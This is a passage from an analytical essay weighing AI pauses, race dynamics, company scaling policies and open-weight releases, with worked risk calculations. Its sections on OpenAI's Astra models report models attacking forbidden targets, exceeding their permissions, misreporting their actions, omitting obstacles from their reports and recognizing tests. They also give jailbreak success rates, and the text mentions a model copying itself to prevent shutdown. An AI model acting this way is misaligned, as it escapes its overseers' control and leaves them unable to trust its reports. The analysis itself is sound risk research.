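A pause can also fail because of how people carry it out. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. If governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may be less willing to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI research into secretive military programs. Badly designed rules could make safety researchers spend their time on paperwork instead of reducing risk. The powers needed to enforce a strict pause could also make a government more authoritarian.

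Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause while nobody uses them to train stronger models, so AI might jump ahead when the pause ends. Gan finds that this jump could sometimes reduce risk. In one case, safety research achieves nothing and computing power keeps growing during a 12-month pause at the start. The company then moves quickly through the stages where its models are most dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead. But Gan assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about a jump think faster advances give developers less time to notice problems. If they are right, the jump would reduce risk by less or increase it.

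The side effects also depend on who pauses. A company that is ahead can use its lead for extra safety work, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, but leads currently last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer and is harder to end. An international ban could prevent development from continuing elsewhere, but for the same reason it is the most likely to become permanent.

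### The proposals of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow improvements in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He claims that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement between governments, but he does not propose to halt training.

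Whether a year or two would be enough depends on how fast safety research advances. If it lowers a 20 percent risk by a tenth each year, the risk after two years is still 16 percent. To halve the risk in that time, research would have to cut the remaining risk by 29 percent each year, and to bring it down to 1 percent, by 78 percent each year. Amodei is optimistic because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

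In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train and examine their models, and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His argument is an important correction to any model in which δ falls just because time passes. In Gan's scenario, for example, a company that pauses by moving its research computing power into safety learns about four times as fast as one that uses the pause only to serve customers.

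Amodei's second essay also sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without much argument. This matters because the case for a short delay fails if careful work doesn't lower the risk quickly.

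Anthropic has promised a much shorter delay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. Even if safety research halved the risk every year, a 14-day delay would lower a 20 percent risk only to 19.5 percent. Six such delays, one for each further generation of models that Häggström assumes, would lower it to about 17 percent. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, so it is fairer to judge the waiting period by what follows it.

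Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with help from AI, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

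Much of this dispute is about how fast safety work will progress, and some is about what other countries would do. The two sides may also have different values. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, the kind of loss that delays in medicine cause. The AI Futures Project says its proposals focus on minimizing existential risk. People with these two priorities could choose different dates even if they agreed on every probability.

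How far apart they would be depends on the initial risk. If the launch risk falls by a tenth each year and the background risk is again 0.05 percent, the best waiting times are:

| Initial launch risk | Counting future generations | 1% risk ceiling | Counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 years | 15 years | Launch at once |
| 20% | 36 years | 28 years | 8 months |
| 99% | 51 years | 44 years | 16 years |

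At 5 percent, whether to pause at all depends on the planner's values, because only the planner who ignores future generations and has no ceiling would launch now. At 99 percent, all three planners would wait well over a decade.

The last row is close to the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think ruin is almost certain. They call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they also suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity eventually build superintelligence safely, which amounts to a plan for speeding up safety research. Someone who shares their risk estimate could support a long ban even if they cared only about people alive today. Critics who point to the patients AI might save therefore also need to show that the estimate is too high or that safety research could reduce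 the risk quickly.

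## Racing a rival

A pause may achieve little if a less careful developer builds the same system in the meantime. A developer in a race therefore has to compare the risk of its own launch with the risk if someone else builds first.

Suppose that if one developer holds back, its rival takes its time and builds advanced AI with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If the developer races, it wins 60 percent of the time, and its own system carries a 20 percent risk. It loses the other 40 percent of the time to a rival that has rushed, at a 50 percent risk. The total risk of racing is

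0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%.

Although the developer is safer than its rival, racing raises the total risk because it makes the rival hurry. Someone minimizing the chance of ruin would therefore hold back. So would someone who limits the risk from their own decisions to 1 percent, because racing carries a 12 percent chance that their own system causes the catastrophe. But if the rival's system carried a 90 percent risk whether or not it rushed, someone minimizing the chance of ruin would race, while someone with the 1 percent limit would still hold back.

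For a developer that maximizes expected value, the choice depends on how good it would be for the rival to succeed. Let the developer's own success be worth 1, the rival's success v and catastrophe 0. Holding back then has an expected value of 0.7v, and racing has an expected value of 0.48 + 0.2v. Racing is better if v is below 0.96, so the developer should race even if it considers the rival's success only 5% less valuable than its own.

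Ruin minimization gives the same advice if a rival's victory can itself be ruin, for example because it would bring a lasting dictatorship:

| What counts as ruin | Risk if the developer holds back | Risk if it races |
|---|---|---|
| Only the catastrophe | 30% | 32% |
| The catastrophe and one in ten rival successes | 37% | 34% |
| The catastrophe and every rival success | 100% | 52% |

Racing becomes the safer choice once more than 4 percent of rival successes count as ruin. Nobody can estimate the chance of a lasting dictatorship that precisely, so the safer choice depends largely on how ruin is defined. In the last row, holding back would make ruin certain, so the developer would race even if its own system carried a 99 percent risk.

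### Who bears the loss

Someone who cares about all of humanity, and who thinks both developers would use AI equally well, sets v at 1 and would want the developer to race only if its own risk were below about 17 percent. A company's shareholders may get almost nothing from a rival's success. If v is 0.1 for them, they gain from racing as long as the company's own risk is below about 92 percent.

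Shareholders would die in a catastrophe too, but this restrains them less than one might expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the winner and loser of a race suffer the same catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race.

This nearly holds in the example. If the company counts the catastrophe as a loss of D, its expected loss is 0.30D if it holds back and 0.32D if it races, so racing adds only 0.02D. With v at 0.1, the company would hold back only if the catastrophe were more than 21 times as bad as winning is good. If racing left the total risk unchanged, no loss would be large enough to make the company hold back.

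Rivalry is only part of the incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits that incentive into discounting, the danger that each company imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A company with no rivals could still move too fast because it was impatient for revenue.

A government has more to lose than a company, but about 96 percent of the people who would die in a human extinction live outside the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

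### Models of the race

The example takes each developer's risk as given, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams choose it. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. The example's 96 percent threshold therefore corresponds to an enmity of just 0.04, and an enmity of 1 makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

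Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cost is ε/n, because the team wins one time in n and then faces the extra risk. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this is 1 or more. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

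| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams, extra teams, and information about the teams' capabilities all make disaster more likely here. Information adds risk because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival does the same to stay ahead.

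*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer a catastrophe from AGI even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

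This seems to support having fewer AI companies, but the result depends on how economists model the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who threaten everyone's survival if their activity crosses an unknown threshold. In that model, going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless.

Firms can also watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop permanently and go on earning from what they have built. If the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops too. Both may continue until disaster strikes if they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, or if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will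 never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but when the firms trust each other moderately, it can give each a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Slowing to the pace of safety then lowers a firm's yearly profit growth by 5 percentage points if both firms slow down, and by 10 points if it slows alone. If the yearly risk is constant once a firm gets ahead of safety, the firms can sustain the slower pace only when that risk is at least 5 percent. Racing remains a stable outcome until the risk exceeds 10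 percent.

These thresholds are far too high for everyone else. Both firms would race at a 4 percent annual risk of disaster, which means a 33 percent chance of disaster over ten years. The firms accept this risk because their own lost profits are the only loss in the model.

Secrecy makes restraint even harder. With a 15 percent discount rate and a yearly risk of 5.5 percent, the slower pace is stable only if firms' new AI systems become public within about a year. Armstrong and colleagues viewed information less favorably because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's restraint. The newer model is the better guide for companies that can see and respond to each other's decisions over several years.

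### Anthropic's policy change

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, worked much like a risk ceiling, although it specified safeguards instead of a probability. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares versions of companies' safety policies, finds that Anthropic had already softened this wording in version 2.0. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the unilateral pause.

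The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits in some respects to following those recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that total risk depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

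In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which weakens the case for joint action. It also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company may be able to build some safeguards alone.

Anthropic has replaced a limit on its own risk with a comparison between its conduct and its competitors'. Someone minimizing the chance of ruin could accept its argument only if pausing would raise the total risk. In the example it would not, because the rival is more careful when nobody is chasing it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise find that if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A firm gives up some of that influence when its promise depends on what its competitors do.

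Another objection is that every company can use the same argument, so all of them may continue even if each would prefer to stop. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that its rivals are not careful enough. In Anthropic's defense, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and the old policy was always open to revision. The strongest argument for the change is that it states openly what Anthropic would probably do anyway. That makes the policy more honest, but it is not evidence that continuing is safer.

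### What governments and companies say about slowing down

Company leaders say they would slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. By September, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

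The US government has been less willing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists the Trump administration among the critics of regulation who cite the risk of falling behind competitors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which limits the speed of development.

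American opinion is more cautious. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

The most detailed proposal for the United States and China is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Whether China's government would accept these terms matters as much as whether Washington would, and models of the race can't predict either decision.

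### When both rules favor an agreement

Suppose the two developers in the example could agree to work carefully, and each kept its present odds of finishing first. The total risk would fall to 5 percent, whoever finished first. The agreement would be worth 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4v) to the developer, more than racing or holding back at any v from 0 to 1. Even if every rival success counted as ruin, the agreement would lower the risk of ruin from 52 to 43 percent. Avoiding ruin and maximizing expected value therefore both favor the agreement, whether or not a rival's success counts as ruin.

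However, the choice depends on the odds of finishing first. If the agreement gave each side an equal chance, a developer that counted every rival success as ruin would face a 52.5 percent risk of ruin and would narrowly prefer to race.

The rival might also cheat. Suppose a successful breach of the agreement lets it win with a rushed system that carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. Someone minimizing the risk of catastrophe should still prefer the agreement if the chance of such a breach is below 56 percent. For someone maximizing expected value who values the rival's success at half their own, the limit is 35 percent. The limit falls to 16 percent for anyone who gives the rival's success no value or counts it as ruin, so the people who fear the rival most need the strictest inspections.

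Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long inspections could hold such an agreement together. In his model, a pause is stable when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could advance faster and leave the other less time to respond. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but under 6 months two years later. The pause remains stable for the following periods:

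| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which the pause is stable |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never stable |

The five-year pause in Plan A is far longer than any of these. The exact lengths depend on payoffs Gan assumes, but his point about growing computing power would apply to any pause during which chip production continues.

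Without an agreement, a country's own caution can backfire. Gan finds that when the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader's companies lowers the risk from the leader but raises the risk to the world. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly across development.

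Facts about the rival could change the choice between racing and holding back. In the example, racing becomes the safer course if the unhurried rival's risk is above 32 percent instead of 30, or if the developer's chance of winning is above two-thirds. It also becomes safer if a rushed rival's risk is below 45 percent, because pushing the rival to rush then adds less risk.

How far behind the rival is also matters. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, which leaves it some room to slow down alone. How much room depends on where the follower's progress comes from. In Gan's example, 81 percent of it initially comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating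 would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Better protection of the leader's research would lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up, making it easier for the leader to pause.

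## Releasing models

A developer that protects its research from rivals still has to decide who may use the finished model. It can offer the model through a service it controls, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can reserve the most dangerous features for selected users, such as security researchers. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing its weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy and run it.

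A company can shut down a service or withdraw a user's access, but it can't recall published weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer can stop further downloads, but existing copies remain and users can pass them on. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model.

A developer can reverse a decision to release a model's weights only before publishing them. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published them two weeks later, on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

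### Irreversible but not ruinous

Many irreversible releases carry no risk of ruin. Nobody can recall the open image models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues judge that open models add considerably to this harm and that defending against it seems hard. An expected-value maximizer might well oppose such a release. A ban on risking ruin doesn't apply to it, because society can still remove images, prosecute offenders and change the law.

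A rule against ruin applies only if the release could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. A model might help a small group create a disease that kills everyone, or it might copy itself and prevent people from shutting it down. A model offered only as a controlled service could do the same, and its owner might switch it off too late. Publishing the weights makes these dangers worse because a developer that discovers them afterwards can do very little about them.

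Offering a model as a service before publishing it therefore has option value, as a pause for testing does, even for a developer that plans to publish. Waiting is less valuable if another developer will soon publish an equally dangerous model.

### What one release adds

Kapoor and colleagues define an open model's marginal risk as the harm it adds beyond that of closed models and older technology. An open model might give accurate information about dangerous viruses, for example, but so does the internet. To estimate marginal risk, they identify a threat, describe the existing danger and defenses, look for evidence that open models add to the danger, consider how easily people could defend against the added danger, and state their assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined left out part of this analysis.

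Research in 2024 found that open models added little risk by helping attackers find software flaws, but that finding is now out of date. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test of browser attacks, compared with 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this conclusion, but the report Epoch lists supports the same conclusion.

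The effect of a release also depends on how soon others would catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, or six months on a stricter test. The real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. For cyber capabilities, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

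Suppose an ability carries a 0.3 percent chance of ruin each year once anyone can download it. A leading company that publishes its model makes the ability available four months early and adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. An open developer whose nearest open rival is one month behind adds only 0.025 points. But if the ability stays available and equally dangerous for 20 years, the total risk is 5.8 percent. Each developer can truthfully claim its own release made little difference, because it assumes the others will publish.

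Four months may also matter more than this calculation implies. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If most of the danger comes before those repairs, an early release adds much more danger than four months of an average year would.

Kapoor and colleagues did not intend their method of assessing marginal risk to settle release decisions alone. They point out that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, which are among the main paths to ruin.

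### Adding up 50 releases

Someone who wants to avoid ruin can agree that each release carries a low risk and still object to the total risk. If 50 releases each add a 0.1 percent chance of ruin, a regulator with a 1 percent ceiling per release would approve all of them, even though the repeated-exposure formula gives a total risk of 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9 percent.

This sum seems to assume that the risks are independent. It doesn't have to, if each 0.1 percent is the chance that a release causes ruin given that the earlier ones haven't. The chances of survival then multiply, however closely the models are related. Independence matters if people estimate the danger of each model on its own, as if no others existed:

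| How the risks are related | Total chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| All 50 models open the same path, so only the earliest adds risk | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 chance that society's defenses are so weak that each release carries a 10% risk; otherwise no risk | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 chance that each release carries a 1% risk; otherwise no risk | 3.9% |
| Independent risks | 4.9% |

The risks of actual releases are correlated, because developers use similar methods and a model that merely matches existing ones gives attackers little that is new. This makes 4.9 percent too high for 50 similar models. But developers also keep releasing more capable models, so the risk per release may rise. If it starts at 0.01 percent and grows by a tenth with each release, the total risk over 50 releases is 11 percent.

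Kapoor and colleagues warn that if many services depend on the same model, one flaw can make them all fail together. Such failures may be rarer than independent ones, but they can be more severe because they leave fewer working systems to recover with. Open models could reduce this danger because people can adapt them in different ways.

To keep the total risk below 1 percent, a regulator would have to limit the risk from each of the 50 releases to about 0.02 percent. No assessor could measure a probability that small, so companies instead set limits on what a model can do, which they can test.

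### OpenAI's thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent "severe harm", which includes disasters far smaller than human extinction. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to such harm more dangerous, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes the company's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

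These thresholds resemble risk ceilings because a model's benefits don't change them. But crossing one leads to safeguards rather than a ban on release, and OpenAI doesn't state the probability below which a risk counts as sufficiently small. According to the same news report's title, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model. That would make sense if only marginal risk matters, but not under a fixed ceiling, because a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer.

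On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September 1, the company was convinced that the model had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and develop attacks across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It had trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitors that can stop unauthorized actions, and it allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

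OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber limits, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed is 36 percent. This is not a forecast of misuse, because OpenAI has further layers of protection, but it shows how hard it is to turn a company's test results into a probability that can be compared with a ceiling on risk.

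An expected-value maximizer could have supported this release because defenders and ordinary users benefit, most cyberattacks cause damage that society can repair, and OpenAI can withdraw access if something goes wrong. However, the safeguards interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

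Someone applying a rule against ruin would worry more that a model able to break into protected systems might escape its developer's control. Keeping Astra from the public would not have removed that danger, which also exists during training and testing. The evidence on Astra's behavior was mixed. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. But AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

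### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on September 28 that it would not, because in some tests the model exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is always a trade-off in safety and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint reports that part of the trade-off was between the new model's greater persistence on difficult tasks and the danger of unauthorized actions.

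Maximizing expected value would probably have led to the same decision. Suppose GPT-6.1 would have been worth $500 million a month more than GPT-6 Astra, which customers could still use, and that fixing GPT-6.1 took two months. The delay would have cost $1 billion. It would have been worthwhile if it removed a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion accident or, at Jones's $10 million per life, a 1 in 80 million chance of killing all 8 billion people. Jones's value is a U.S. figure, but using a tenth of it would raise the required reduction in risk only to 1 in 8 million.

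The answer could change if shelving the model delayed the whole transition to advanced AI. About 8.5 million people, or 0.1 percent of humanity, die in 50 days. If advanced AI would have given all of them very long lives, a planner who counts only existing people would need a 50-day delay to reduce the risk of ruin by about 0.1 percentage points to justify it. But keeping one version from customers probably delays the transition by much less than 50 days, since the company can keep developing the next one.

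Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra is also at the Critical cyber level, and is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for helping to improve AI systems. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) notes that tighter limits make it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

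However, GPT-6.2's reports on its work more often leave out obstacles it met, and in early tests it was worse at resisting attempts to get around its rules. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have fixed enough of the problem, or accepted more of it in exchange for a better product. Only results for both versions on the same tests could show which. Even those would be hard to interpret because GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae, shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested.

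### The case for openness

A hosted service can deliver many of AI's benefits, but releasing a model's weights adds others. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and researchers can repeat an experiment years later even if the developer has retired the model.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, calls this claim overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that criminals can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defenses. His objection is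 strong for organizations with old software and few engineers, but weaker for browser makers and cloud companies, which can repair a flaw for all their users at once.

The argument about power bears more directly on ruin. Developers of closed models alone decide what those models will do, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models spread that decision among more people. They doubt that openness would do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers, so those who control the most computing power would keep a large advantage.

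If a lasting dictatorship counts as ruin, publishing a model could still lower the total risk of ruin. Suppose publishing adds 0.4 percentage points of risk from misuse but lowers the chance of such a dictatorship from 3 to 2 percent. Someone minimizing the total risk would publish, but a defender of the ruin ban would refuse because the release itself adds the 0.4 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either effect, so people who share the aim of minimizing ruin can easily disagree about whether to publish.

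### Which releases remain disputed

An expected-value maximizer compares publishing a model's weights with the best alternative. If the alternative is a controlled service, the break-even risk is low, because the service can provide most of the same benefits, including new medicines. Suppose publishing would make the future 1 percent better than the service would. The maximizer would then accept only about 1 percentage point of added risk from publishing, even if they would accept a far higher risk to launch advanced AI at all. Bostrom's 97 percent figure applies to the decision to launch, so it doesn't support publishing the weights.

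| Release | Maximizing expected value | Avoiding ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights no more capable than existing open models | Publish if the benefits exceed ordinary harms | No objection if the release adds no new path to ruin |
| A new model with a dangerous fault that a short delay could fix | Wait | Wait |
| A powerful new model whose dangers testers don't yet understand | Offer a limited service before publishing | Offer a limited service only if its own risk is low enough |
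| Weights that would let a small group kill everyone | Keep closed, unless openness prevents a comparable loss | Keep closed; someone minimizing ruin makes the same exception |
| Weights months ahead of other open models, with a 0.1% risk of ruin | Publish if openness improves the future by more than about 0.1% | A ceiling of 0.02% per release forbids it |

The last case is the hardest to settle, because it depends on whether a 0.1 percent risk is acceptable for the sake of openness and on how many more developers will ask to take the same risk. Governments are also poorly prepared for it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models but does not so far seem to cover open models, which, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.
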